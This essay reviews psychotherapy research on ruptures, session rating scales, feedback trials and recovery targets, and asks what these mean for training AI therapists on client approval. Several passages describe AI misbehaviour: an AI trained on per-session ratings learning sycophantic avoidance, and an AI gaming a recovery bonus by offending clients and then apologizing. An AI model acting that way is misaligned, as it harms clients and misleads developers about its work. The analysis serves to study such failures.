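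In 2018, Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran pooled 11 studies of rupture repair, covering 1,314 patients. According to *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, the correlation between repair and better outcomes was 0.29, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.47. The correlation was 0.24 in an earlier analysis of three studies.

As with the alliance itself, it is unclear whether repairing a rupture causes improvement. Suppose two clients snap at their therapists in session six. One has slept well for a fortnight and readily accepts an apology. The other feels no better than when treatment began and sees little reason to forgive. The first client will probably end up healthier even if the apology made no difference. People who get on well with others may also find it easier both to repair a rupture and to recover, and not all of the studies controlled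 for such differences.

Studies that train therapists in repair are a better test, because a client's progress can't influence whether her therapist was trained beforehand. Eubanks, Muran and Safran also pooled these studies. Slides published by ESSPD (2025), a European society for research on personality disorders, give the effect of training on patients' outcomes as d = 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Kaiser reports that training did help the patients of cognitive behavioral therapists. A benefit in one group is weak evidence when the overall result is so uncertain, because one of several groups will often look better by chance.

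Repair could still help clients even though the effect of training is small. A correlation of 0.29 corresponds to a d of about 0.62. If repair caused a benefit that large, and training led to a successful repair for one additional client in three, the average benefit across all clients would be about 0.21. This is almost exactly the effect found in the training studies, though their results are also consistent with no effect.

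Repair is probably more useful for some clients than for others. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose assessing at intake how a person tends to handle strained relationships. Depending on the result, repair would be the main method of treatment, an addition to another treatment, or left out. They base this scheme on clinical experience and say it still needs testing. If the scheme is right, the client who is afraid of buses might need little more than an apology before continuing with the bus rides.

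### Clinicians and language models on the same ruptures

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 mental health clinicians and trainees with three language models: ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each containing one or two signs of rupture from the 3RS manual. Each participant read seven conversations, named the type of rupture, described how to respond, and rated a reply from each model.

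All three models put every rupture in the correct one of six broad categories, while 73 percent of the clinicians' answers were correct. For the 14 specific signs, the models were right in 90 to 100 percent of cases and the clinicians in 56 percent.

An answer counted as "right" if it matched the label the researchers had in mind when they wrote the conversation. Clinicians who knew the 3RS well agreed with its broad categories more often, but years of experience made no clear difference. In one conversation, all seven clinicians thought the client was withdrawing by giving minimal answers, while the official label was defensiveness, a form of confrontation. Since all seven agreed, the label may be wrong. Several clinicians also wanted to know how the client normally talked, because short answers are little evidence of withdrawal in someone who always gives them.

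The models did less well at repair. Their replies averaged 2.99 on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 5, with no reliable difference between the models. Clinicians often thought a reply began well, by acknowledging the problem, but then moved to a solution too quickly or attributed unexpressed feelings to the client. The score is hard to interpret because nobody rated replies written by the clinicians. The models also had to pick one strategy and write one reply, whereas clinicians could describe several steps.

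In 11 of the 21 conversations, Gemini proposed changing the task or the goal. Sometimes a client objects because the task is wrong, but if she objects to a bus ride out of fear, changing the task may just help her avoid buses.

The clinicians disagreed about how far a chatbot should agree with its user. One said that "sycophancy helps" because the client in the conversation needed validation. Another objected that agreement doesn't challenge a person's thinking, and a third associated too much agreement with avoidance. Others thought the chatbot should agree first and challenge the client later. One suggested telling the client that it was fine to stop for today and making sure they could return to the subject another day.

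That last reply could be a good repair or the start of a long avoidance, depending on whether they return to the issue. A clinician who scored only that reply would have to guess what came next, as with a validating remark. Averaging several clinicians' scores would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

### Scoring the dip without the repair

Suppose an AI therapist notices in the fourth session that a client is agreeing listlessly to everything. If it carries on pleasantly, she will rate this session and each of the next five 36 out of 40. If it asks whether something is bothering her, she will admit that she is angry about the pace of the exercises, leave upset and rate the session 29. They will agree on a new plan in the next session, which she will rate 37, and she will rate each of the following four 39.

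| Sessions counted | Carrying on, total | Asking, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 29 |
| 2 | 72 | 66 |
| 4 | 144 | 144 |
| 6 | 216 | 222 |

If the developer scores each session alone, the AI loses 7 points for asking and gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow, so it learns to keep the conversation pleasant instead. This is myopic training again, applied to whole sessions rather than single replies. Adding up the ratings would favor asking, but only from the fifth session on, and only if the client stays that long. High ratings make the problem worse, because a client who normally gives 36 out of 40 can drop by 36 points but rise by only 4.

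Repairing the rupture quickly avoids the loss. If the client and the AI do so before the fourth session ends, she may feel relieved and rate the session at 38. A session-level reward would then favor asking the question that upset her, although a reward for each reply could still penalize it.

If a developer tried to fix this by giving the AI extra points whenever a rating recovered after a dip, the AI could earn them by offending clients and then apologizing, much as a recommender can earn clicks by changing its users. A dip is also not a good sign in itself, since ruptures are associated with worse outcomes on average. The rating of 29 could equally have come from a client whom the AI had misunderstood and who would not return.

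## What session rating scales can register

If a client's rating falls from 36 to 29, the therapist can at least ask about the change. Most clients' ratings start near the top of the scale and stay there, varying by far less than seven points.

### How close to the top

In *Ceiling Effects Indicate a Possible Threshold Structure for Working Alliance*, Meier and Feeley (2021) made 92 estimates of the ceiling effect from 37 studies with 6,439 participants. They found moderate to large effects on several questionnaires, in both men and women and across ages and ethnic groups. In one study, 2,990 clients filled in the Session Rating Scale (SRS) at each of seven sessions. Their scores clustered near the maximum from the start, and slightly more so as therapy went on.

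Researchers usually measure a ceiling effect by counting the standard deviations between the average score and the highest possible score. On a bell curve, about three fit. If only one or two fit, many scores must be crowded near the top.

*Spanish Versions of the Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale* (Andrade-González, Rodrigo-Holgado and colleagues, 2021) gives typical SRS totals for 59 patients at a Madrid hospital, most of whom had attempted suicide.

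| Session | Average total out of 40 | Patients below the cut-off of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 | 46% |
| 3 | 36.3 | 29% |
| 5 | 36.3 | 25% |
| 7 | 37.5 | 15% |
| 8 | 37.7 | 21% |

At the first session, the maximum score was only 0.86 standard deviations above the average, and by the eighth it was only 0.58 above. In American data, about 24 percent of totals fall below 36, so a client who gives 35 out of 40 has given a lower score than about three quarters of clients.

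Even people who did not choose their helper give high ratings. Meier (2022), in *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, used records of 616 American parolees in a study of drug treatment. About half of them rated both their counselor and their parole officer, who can help send them back to prison, on seven statements from the Working Alliance Inventory. The counselors averaged 27.1 out of a possible 35, and the parole officers averaged 26.9.

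Forty-four percent of parolees gave the same answer to all seven statements about the counselor, and 47 percent did so for the parole officer. That answer was usually a 4 or a 5 on the five-point scale. Only 17 percent gave the same answer throughout an eight-item questionnaire about anger, sadness and other negative emotions. For nearly half of these people, then, the seven statements provided no more information than one would have.

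### Pairs that cannot be ranked

Suppose a developer compares an AI therapist's sessions in pairs and rewards whatever the AI did in the higher-rated one. If 60 percent of sessions receive the maximum score, both sessions in a random pair will have it 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the ratings for those pairs don't show which session to reward. Another 48 percent of pairs match a maximum score with a lower one, and only 16 percent compare two sessions that both scored below the maximum. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not change these percentages.

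Comparing each client's ratings only with her other ratings can produce even more ties. If every perfect score comes from a client who always gives perfect scores, at least 60 percent of the pairs of ratings from the same client will be tied.

A perfect-score rate of 60 percent is realistic. In *The psychometric properties and treatment outcomes associated with two measures*, Mahon, Minami and Brown analyzed records of 147,399 adults in ordinary clinics, who rated the alliance on one of two three-statement forms. On one form, more than 70 percent gave a perfect score at the first assessment, which would leave about half of all random pairs of clients tied. On the other, just over 40 percent gave a perfect score, which would leave about 16 percent of pairs tied. The first form includes "My therapy was helpful" and the second "I understand and agree with my treatment plan", so the choice of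 statements may matter a good deal, although the clinics that used the two forms may also have differed.

### Satisfied, polite or already gone

Perhaps most clients are pleased with their therapists. Meier and Feeley suggest that clients soon come to regard the relationship as established and rate it highly from then on. Meier thinks this also explains the uniform answers, because a parolee with a good overall impression of someone would agree with every favorable statement about that person.

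Meier thinks it less likely that the parolees were trying to look good, since that should have made their answers on the other questionnaires uniform too. But a parolee could be guarded about his parole officer and still admit to a bad temper. Meier acknowledges that some parolees may have doubted that their answers were confidential.

Polite clients might give higher ratings when they know the therapist will see the form. Reese and colleagues tested this in 2013, according to Watson-Gaze's *Clients' Perspectives of the Working Alliance Inventory* (2017). Clients gave similar ratings whether or not the therapist was in the room, and whether or not they knew the therapist would read them. Their ratings were also unrelated to how much they generally wanted to make a good impression. Being watched is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for high scores. Politeness is harder to rule out,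 because considerate clients may be generous even in private, and if private scores are already near the maximum, they have little room to rise when the therapist is watching. *Social Desirability, Formation of the Therapeutic Alliance, and Dyadic Adjustment* (2012), a study of couples therapy, found that men who cared more about making a good impression reported a better alliance, but it did not find this among women.

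Watson-Gaze also interviewed 22 clients about how they fill in the short form of the Working Alliance Inventory. Most said they answered honestly and that their high ratings reflected good experiences. Two admitted to raising their scores. Others might have done so without noticing, or not wanted to tell an interviewer.

One experienced client thought aloud while rating the twelve statements. By the eleventh, she said, "I'm not really thinking about the question", and she gave it a 5 because she had given 5s to similar statements. The twelfth says that the way she and her therapist are working on her problem is correct. She nearly always answers "Always", even though she wonders whether she is missing out on something else, so her score does not show a doubt that a therapist would have wanted to hear about.

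Other clients had trouble with the wording. Several did not know what it meant for a therapist to "appreciate" them, and replaced the word with "respect". Some thought a therapist either likes a client or doesn't, so a scale from "Seldom" to "Always" made little sense to them. Clients also based early ratings partly on hope. One rated her first session by the potential she saw in the treatment.

Nearly all of these clients were seeing trainees, and some believed that their ratings counted toward the trainee's grade. All of them had also stayed in therapy. One man said that if he thought his therapist disliked him, he wouldn't put it on the form: "I just wouldn't show up the next time." His departure would be another case of survivor bias, which could partly explain why scores in the two SRS samples started high, since both samples included only clients who stayed for all seven sessions. It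 can't explain why scores rose over those sessions, because the same people gave ratings throughout.

Sincere satisfaction probably explains many high ratings, and it is the explanation most favorable to using them. But if a client forms a good opinion of her therapist early on and reports it every week, her scores reflect her view of the therapist rather than of each session. Even if she answers honestly, they may not show whether the fifth session helped her more than the fourth.

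### Ratings of exposure sessions

Some therapists avoid exposure because they fear it will damage the relationship. *In-Session Exposure Tasks and Therapeutic Alliance Across the Treatment of Childhood Anxiety* (Kendall, Marker and colleagues, 2009) tested for such damage in 86 children with anxiety disorders. The researchers randomly assigned 47 to family cognitive behavioral therapy, with exposure tasks in sessions 9 to 16, and 39 to a program of education, support and attention without exposure. The children, both parents and the therapists rated the alliance.

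In both groups the alliance grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Kendall's team also compared the exposure group's ratings before and after the tasks began, and found no sign of a rupture. Two smaller pieces of evidence are consistent with this. The review *Therapeutic Alliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy in Child and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of OCD in which exposure did not harm the alliance. In *Increasing the Efficacy of Treatment for Socially Anxious Youth*, children rated the alliance slightly higher at the end of a program that included exposure than at the beginning, but a sample of five is weak evidence.

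Clients often give demanding sessions good ratings, so the common assumption that they mark a session down because it frightened them is unsafe. Adults can also tell a hard session from a bad one. Kooistra's PTSD patients, for example, looked back fairly favorably on a very burdensome session.

The children in Kendall's trial had eight sessions to get to know their therapists before the exposure began. An AI that proposed a bus ride in its first conversation would not have that advantage. An average over 47 children could also hide a few who were badly upset, or miss a small dip. A questionnaire with a strong ceiling effect may not register a mild loss of trust.

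If clients still give high ratings to sessions that include exposure, an AI therapist trained on those ratings won't learn to avoid it. But it won't learn to use exposure either if a client gives the same score of 39 to a session spent riding a bus as exposure and a session spent chatting pleasantly about buses.

### Depth and smoothness

A form can distinguish these two sessions if it asks about comfort and value separately. The psychologist William Stiles developed the Session Evaluation Questionnaire (SEQ), which consists of 21 pairs of opposite adjectives with seven points between them. *The Role of Subjective Well‐Being in Therapist Responsiveness and Session Evaluation* gives "shallow–deep" and "worthless–valuable" as examples from the depth scale, and "rough–smooth" and "tense–relaxed" as examples from the smoothness scale. Each scale's score, from 1 to 7, is the average rating of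 five pairs. Two other scales cover the client's mood after the session.

Stiles, Reynolds and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation and description in measures of psychotherapy session impact on clients*, analyzed 2,414 sessions with 218 clients and treat depth and smoothness as independent. A client who found a session rough was about as likely as anyone else to find it deep. An invented example shows what a single score would lose:

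| Session | Smoothness | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus ride, frightening but worthwhile | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Friendly chat that leads nowhere | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Tense session in which the therapist misreads the problem | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A reader can't tell the bus ride from the chat by the average, or from the misunderstanding by smoothness alone. Northern Arizona University's *Session Rating Form* (2012) has one item for each quality. A client who agrees that "The session was smooth; I felt comfortable" marks 4, and one who found it rough and uncomfortable marks 0. Adding up the items therefore lowers a session's score for being uncomfortable, which the SRS does not do directly.

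Depth ratings record the client's opinion of a session on the day. They would be a tempting reward for an AI therapist because even a frightening session can score high, but a member of an encounter group might also have called a humiliating evening deep and powerful. In a 1990 study by Stiles and co-workers, SEQ scores were unrelated to improvement.

### Asking what got in the way

Newer questionnaires cover unhelpful experiences directly. The Session Reactions Scale-3 (Řiháček, Elliott and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to the SRS despite the similar name, lists 32 reactions, or 14 in its brief version. Clients rate each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) and can add their own. The helpful reactions include realizing something new and feeling relieved. The hindering ones include feeling stuck, feeling worse and lacking direction.

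On the long form, the totals for helpful and hindering reactions were almost unrelated (r = −0.08), so a session could score high on both. Sessions that stirred up strong emotions tended to score higher on helpful reactions (r = 0.50) and, less strongly, on hindering ones (r = 0.28). This is roughly what one would expect if strong emotion is both part of useful work and unpleasant.

A therapist could learn more from the pattern of answers than from the total. Clients who reported on the brief form that they felt worse after a session usually also reported feeling stuck and without direction. If the client on the bus felt worse but not stuck or without direction, her therapist would have reason to think she understood the purpose of the ride. The interviews with veterans who had quit trauma-focused therapy also suggest that this understanding matters.

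These forms also have a floor effect, the reverse of the ceiling problem. The average for "feeling worse" was 1.34, and at least half of the 265 clients answered "not at all". Řiháček's team had already softened the wording of the hindering items because clients seldom endorsed the older ones.

They recruited people online, some of whom were recalling a session from almost four weeks earlier. The first survey attracted so many careless answers that the team kept only 242 of the 1,531 people who had finished it and passed the attention checks. The team treated similar ratings on the helpful and hindering items as one sign of carelessness, so they may also have removed some of the most interesting clients, those who really had found a session both very useful and very unpleasant. They compared the new forms with other questionnaires about sessions, not with later symptoms, and studies of the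 earlier versions disagree on whether clients' reactions predict outcome.

### When a score changes

If nearly everyone's score is high, a change in one person's score may be more informative than its level. Mahon, Brown and Simon (2021), in *The Relationship Between Session-to-Session Change on a Therapeutic Alliance Measure and Outcome*, examined this in 1,875 clients who had five sessions. The clients' average alliance score correlated at 0.05 with their improvement, and the change in score between the second and fifth sessions correlated at 0.13. These correlations account for 0.25 percent and 1.7 percent of the variation in improvement, so the change was a better predictor than the average but still a very weak one. Clients who gave perfect scores at every session did not have the best outcomes.

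In the analysis of 147,399 adults, the direction of change in a client's score mattered more than its size. On the form on which perfect scores were most common, more than 63 percent of clients had the same score at the end as at the start, while scores rose for about 26 percent and fell for less than 11 percent. Clients whose scores rose improved slightly more than those whose scores stayed the same. Clients whose scores fell improved much less, even if the drop was a single point on a 12-point scale. Mahon and colleagues therefore advise therapists to note only whether a score is better, the same or worse.

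By this rule, a therapist whose client usually gives 40 should ask about a 38, even though 38 is above the SRS cut-off. But clients fill in the form by marking a line, so a difference of a point or so may only reflect a careless mark.

The alliance scores explained at most 2 percent of the variation in outcome, however the researchers analyzed them. The last score predicted outcome best, but most of any improvement had already happened by then, so a falling score may reflect a treatment that is already failing rather than predict failure. Two of the three researchers are associated with the consulting firm behind the database, and the firm helps clinics collect such ratings.

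Missing ratings can also be informative. In the five-session study, clients rated the previous session at the start of the next one, as part of a longer questionnaire. Those who left the alliance items blank at the second or third session had improved less by then than those who answered. Averaging only the completed ratings would leave these clients out.

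## Randomized tests of client feedback and client satisfaction

Changes in a client's scores could be useful if they prompt her therapist to act, even if they predict little by themselves. Researchers have tested this in more than sixty studies, typically by giving some therapists their clients' scores and comparing their results with those of therapists who did not see scores.

### Two feedback systems

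The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS) pairs the Session Rating Scale (SRS) with a form of the same length, the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS). Before each session, the client marks four lines on the ORS to show how she is doing personally, in close relationships, in social roles such as work, and overall. She and the therapist start the session by discussing the result. At the end she rates the session on the SRS, and they discuss that too. *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry* (van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch trial in which therapists had to ask for suggestions even when the SRS total was above 36. If the ORS score had not improved over the first few sessions, the therapist had to consult a colleague and consider other treatments.

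The other widely tested system uses the Outcome Questionnaire (OQ-45), which has 45 statements about symptoms, relationships and social roles. Higher scores are worse. The more advanced systems compare each client's progress with that of earlier patients, as de Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*. Suppose a client starts at 90, and people who started there usually score between 70 and 92 by the fifth session. If she scores 96 at that session, the therapist gets an alert that she is "not on track". Some systems add clinical support tools, such as further questionnaires on the alliance or the client's motivation, with advice on how to respond to the answers.

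An OQ-45 alert is based on how the client is doing, not on her opinion of the session. PCOMS does ask for that opinion, using the Session Rating Scale (SRS), but its trials test the SRS together with the Outcome Rating Scale and the conversations about both forms. Neither kind of trial can show what the SRS adds by itself.

### The case for feedback, and the pooled results

Therapists may need the alerts because they are poor at noticing when therapy is failing. In a study that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists were asked to predict which of 550 patients would end therapy worse off. They named 3, but 40 got worse.

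Michael Lambert, who developed the OQ-45 system, and Kenichi Shimokawa give the most favorable summary. According to *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, the protocol of the Dutch trial, they pooled six trials of the OQ-45 and three of PCOMS and found effects between 0.23 and 0.33. About 5 to 10 percent of adults in routine care deteriorate, and they concluded that feedback could halve that number. The benefit seemed largest for clients who were off track and whose therapists also had support tools. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction*, another trial protocol, cites an effect of 0.70 for this group.

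Larger reviews have found smaller effects. A 2021 meta-analysis of 58 studies by de Jong and colleagues found an effect of 0.15 for all clients and 0.17 for those off track. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect of 0.15 is a difference of 0.9 points. Feedback also reduced dropout slightly. If 20 percent of clients would drop out without feedback, the estimate implies that about 17 percent would drop out with it. For off-track clients whose therapists had support tools, de Jong and colleagues report effects of 0.35 to 0.49, well above the effect of feedback alone. *Progress feedback in children and adolescents with internalizing and externalizing symptoms* lists other meta-analyses with effects ranging from 0.07, which was not statistically significant, to 0.27.

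A benefit of 0.15 would still justify a few minutes of form-filling, if it is real. The main reason to doubt it is that most trials measure success with the same questionnaire that therapist and client have been discussing. Østergård and colleagues raised this problem in a 2020 meta-analysis. Gondek, Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues (2016), in *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice*, list a trial with couples in which the ORS was both the feedback tool and the outcome measure. A woman who goes over her ORS with her therapist every week knows that they both hope her scores will rise, and she may mark it a little higher than she feels. The trial would then record a benefit even if she were no better off than a woman in the comparison group, who has less reason to inflate her scores. A Cochrane review graded the evidence on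 feedback as low in quality and recommended stronger designs.

### Feedback during a crisis

Van Oenen's team avoided the problem by adding two questionnaires that therapists and patients did not discuss, the OQ-45 and the 53-symptom Brief Symptom Inventory (BSI). Their patients were in much worse condition than the students and couples in the earlier PCOMS trials. A crisis team in Amsterdam had taken them on because of suicide risk, psychosis, or a sudden collapse at home. The researchers randomly assigned 370 people to usual care with or without PCOMS. The same therapists treated both groups, so differences between therapists could not explain the results.

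| Questionnaire | Group | Start | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI (lower is better) | Usual care | 1.88 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| | With feedback | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.22 |
| OQ-45 (lower is better) | Usual care | 94.0 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| | With feedback | 90.2 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| ORS (higher is better) | Usual care | 12.8 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| | With feedback | 13.4 | 18.1 | 17.8 |

At 12 weeks, the time the researchers had chosen in advance for the main comparison, feedback made no difference on the BSI. At six weeks, the patients with feedback were doing worse, as 32 percent had improved by at least half a standard deviation, compared with 51 percent in usual care. Van Oenen and colleagues suggest that people in a crisis want someone to take charge, and that seeing each week how badly they are doing may demoralize them.

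The setback at six weeks is less certain than the lack of benefit at twelve weeks because the six-week result was one of several comparisons. Only 129 patients filled in the BSI at twelve weeks, partly because many had already finished treatment, so the lack of benefit is also uncertain.

Van Oenen and colleagues point out that the ORS alone would not have revealed the harm, and they suspect that patients gave socially desirable answers on it. Their figures support that suspicion only weakly. By six weeks, ORS scores had risen by 5.9 points in usual care and 4.7 with feedback, a difference in the same direction as on the other questionnaires but not statistically significant. Still, nobody using the ORS alone would have stopped the program. The therapists also liked the program, rating it on average 74 out of 95 at the start and 72 at the end.

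The severity of clients' problems may explain why results differ so much between trials. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strongest for common problems such as depression and anxiety, and they cite studies of severe mood and personality disorders in which feedback had no effect or may have done harm. Therapists' ability to respond to an alert also seems to matter. In one randomized trial, off-track clients did better when their therapists received alerts and had training in how to respond. In other studies, alerts without instructions for responding did not help and may have discouraged people.

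### A score to read and a score to raise

In all of these trials, a person reads the score and decides what it means. Suppose a client who is angry about the pace of her exercises rates a session 29. Under PCOMS, the therapist asks why, and that low score may be the most useful one that month. A therapist whose pay depended on high ratings would prefer not to receive low scores, and could discourage the client from giving them by looking hurt.

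Therapists can also decide not to act on an alert. It may go off during a temporary setback, which some patients with PTSD have when trauma work begins. A therapist who doesn't expect this may abandon a treatment that was about to help, when they could have explained the setback and continued.

Neither a positive result for feedback nor van Oenen's disappointing one is therefore evidence for or against training an AI to maximize the same scores, because no one in these trials was trying to maximize them. The danger in maximizing approval is that people may approve of something that does them no good, and this seems to have happened in some randomized trials.

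### Debriefing after trauma

In psychological debriefing, a counselor meets people soon after a frightening event, often only once, and takes them through what happened and how they felt. The practice spread widely, and people who receive it often say it helped. But a Cochrane review of the trials found no evidence that a single session prevents PTSD. In a three-year follow-up published in 2000, Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs found that road accident victims randomly assigned to debriefing were worse off than those assigned to no debriefing.

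However, studies do not usually find harm. For *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006) wrote to women four to six years after they had taken part in a randomized trial. The trial's six-month results had left open the possibility of harm. At the later follow-up, women who had discussed the birth with a midwife had similar levels of depression and general health to the others. Only 51 percent replied, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* cites two further reviews, both of low methodological quality, that found no benefit.

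Supporters of debriefing object that trials are hard to run in the chaos after a disaster, and that it may be unethical to refuse help to people who want it. For these reasons, *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, also included studies without random assignment or a comparison group. Such trials are indeed difficult, but studies without a comparison group are especially misleading after an accident, because distress usually fades within weeks with or without help. A man who felt terrible in the ambulance, talked to a kind counselor the next day and felt better by the end of the month could reasonably credit the counselor, even if he would have recovered just as well without the conversation.

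### The Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study

The longest-running example of a program that people liked was a counseling program for boys, not a therapy for a disorder. Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, designed it as an experiment to test his belief that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *Cohort Profile*. Psychologists sorted 650 boys from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, into pairs matched on health, temperament, family and neighborhood. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. From 1939 to 1945, counselors visited these boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored them, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend church and summer camp, and advised their parents. The other boys received nothing. Wartime shortages cut the study to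 253 pairs in 1942.

| Follow-up | Outcome | With a counselor | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Had appeared in court (of 325 each) | 96 | 92 |
| 1956 | Convicted of a serious crime (of 253 each) | 107 | 95 |
| 1975–79 | At least one undesirable outcome | 42% | 32% |
| 2016–18 | Died before age 40 (of 253 each) | 18 | 14 |

The early follow-ups found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord later traced nearly all of the men in middle age, expecting to find benefits that took longer to appear. Instead, men who had had a counselor were more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness or stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure, and more likely to have died before 35. The overall figures of 42 and 32 percent come from McCord (1981).

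Yet NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that about two thirds of the men who had had a counselor felt it had improved their lives. On Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's son recalled men saying "It was one of the best things that happened in my life", and her research assistant remembered others who believed they would have gone to prison without their counselors. These recollections came decades later, and McCord's team got interviews or questionnaires from only about two thirds of all participants. Men with bad memories of the program may have been less willing to respond.

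The men may have been right to be grateful to their counselors. A boy whose counselor taught him to read and took him to the YMCA had good reason to remember him fondly. But he could not observe how his life would have gone without a counselor. The researchers could estimate that from the boys who were assigned no counselor by the coin toss.

McCord eventually suspected that the summer camps caused harm, because boys already in trouble spent long unsupervised hours together there and may have learned from one another. Much of the harm appeared among boys who had gone to camp, but the counselors chose who went and may have chosen the boys most at risk. If McCord was right, a boy could have loved both his counselor and the camp even though the camp harmed him.

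There are also reasons to doubt that the program did lasting harm. The difference in crime appeared only in repeat offending among men who had committed at least one crime, and the coin toss does not guarantee a fair comparison within such a subgroup. A later analysis also found small differences from the start that favored the boys without counselors on 19 of 20 characteristics. For instance, 31 percent of the boys with counselors had an absent father, compared with 23 percent of the others.

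The latest follow-up weakens one of McCord's findings. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, searched death records 72 years after the program ended and found no significant difference between the treated and comparison groups in how long the men lived or what they died of. The treated men's risk of dying before 40 could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to nearly two and a half times that of the comparison group, so a moderate effect remains possible. Death records can't show whether the differences in drinking and mental illness were real. Even on the most generous reading, the boys gained no measurable benefit from more than five years of visits that they later praised.

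### What approval can miss

The Cambridge–Somerville study shows that a program can be popular with the people it was meant to help and still fail them. Approval can still be useful for comparing people within a program. Suppose 67 of 100 men with counselors approved of the program, and 25 of those 67 had a bad outcome, compared with 17 of the 33 who did not approve. The rates of bad outcomes would be 37 and 52 percent, so the men who approved would have done better than those who did not. But the overall rate would be 42 percent, compared with 32 percent for men without counselors, who would have done better than even the men who approved.

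Famous cases can't show how often popular programs fail, because they became famous for being surprising. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) found that 22 of 645 results from 574 studies of crime prevention, or 3.4 percent, were significantly harmful. This is a rough figure, since some harmful programs probably never reached a review and some of the 22 results may be due to chance. It also doesn't separate programs that participants liked from those they disliked. Boot camps were among the programs with the most harmful results, and few of the young offenders sent to them are likely to have thought highly of them. To learn how often approval misleads, researchers would need many trials that recorded both participants' opinions and their later outcomes, including unremarkable trials in which people liked something that worked.

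## Recovery targets in England's NHS Talking Therapies

The National Health Service (NHS) in England judges its main program for depression and anxiety by clients' symptoms rather than by whether clients liked it. NHS Talking Therapies, called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023, grew out of two pilot projects in 2006 and became a national program in 2008. It has since trained and employed more than 10,000 new therapists and practitioners. According to *Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time*, Australia and Norway have adopted versions of it.

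Adults can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. Many with milder problems start with a low-intensity treatment and move on to a more intensive therapy if that isn't enough. People with PTSD or social anxiety go straight to intensive therapy, which can be unpleasant while it lasts. For PTSD, it can include revisiting the place where the trauma happened.

Clients fill in the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 at every session. Those with a particular anxiety disorder, such as panic disorder, should also fill in a questionnaire about that disorder, which replaces the GAD-7 in the official calculations.

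### When a client counts as recovered

The definitions come from NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last updated in March 2024. A client is a clinical case, or "at caseness", if she scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. She has recovered if she was a case at the start and is below both cut-offs at the end. She has reliably improved if her PHQ-9 score has fallen by at least 6 points or her GAD-7 score by at least 4, and neither score has risen by its threshold. Smaller changes could be measurement error. Reliable recovery requires both recovery and reliable improvement.

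Suppose three clients have a GAD-7 score of 7 throughout:

| Client | PHQ-9 at start | PHQ-9 at end | Recovered | Reliably improved | Reliably recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 10 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Paul | 24 | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Rosa | 15 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nina's score fell by one point, which may mean nothing, but it took her below the cut-off. Paul went from severe to moderate depression and does not count as recovered. The reliable recovery measure excludes Nina but still does not count Paul's improvement. To recover reliably, clients who start from 10 to 15 on the PHQ-9 need to lose 6 points, while someone who starts at 20 needs to lose 11 and Paul needs to lose 15. *Incentives in Healthcare Systems* points out that a measure based on the size of the change would count improvement in people whose scores stay above the cut-off.

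Clients like Nina are rare. In NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026*, 28,245 clients recovered, 26,713 of them reliably, so only about 5 percent of those who recovered did so without reliably improving. Clients like Paul are much more common. In the same month, 39,559 clients reliably improved. Even after subtracting all 2,448 clients who were not cases to begin with, at least 10,398 reliably improved without reliably recovering.

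These measures compare the first score with the last, so a temporary setback mid-treatment does not worsen the figures unless the client leaves during it. In this respect, they suit exposure therapy better than ratings after each session do.

Recovery targets can still reward avoidance. If the questionnaire for the specific disorder is missing, the calculation falls back on the GAD-7, which has no item about avoidance. Suppose a woman who is afraid of buses starts with a GAD-7 score of 9 and a PHQ-9 score of 6. She gives up buses entirely, feels calmer, and ends at 7 and 6. She counts as recovered, but not as reliably recovered. NHS England warns therapists about a similar problem in PTSD, where intrusive memories may become less frequent because the client is avoiding more reminders. It recommends checking the answers about avoidance separately.

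### The targets and the latest results

The program aimed to match the results of clinical trials, which it took to mean a recovery rate of at least 50 percent. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reported a rate of 45 percent some years into the program. Services first reached 50 percent in January 2017 and have stayed close to it since. The rate was 50.5 percent in 2024–25 and 50.1 percent in 2025–26, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). Clients had 8.6 sessions on average.

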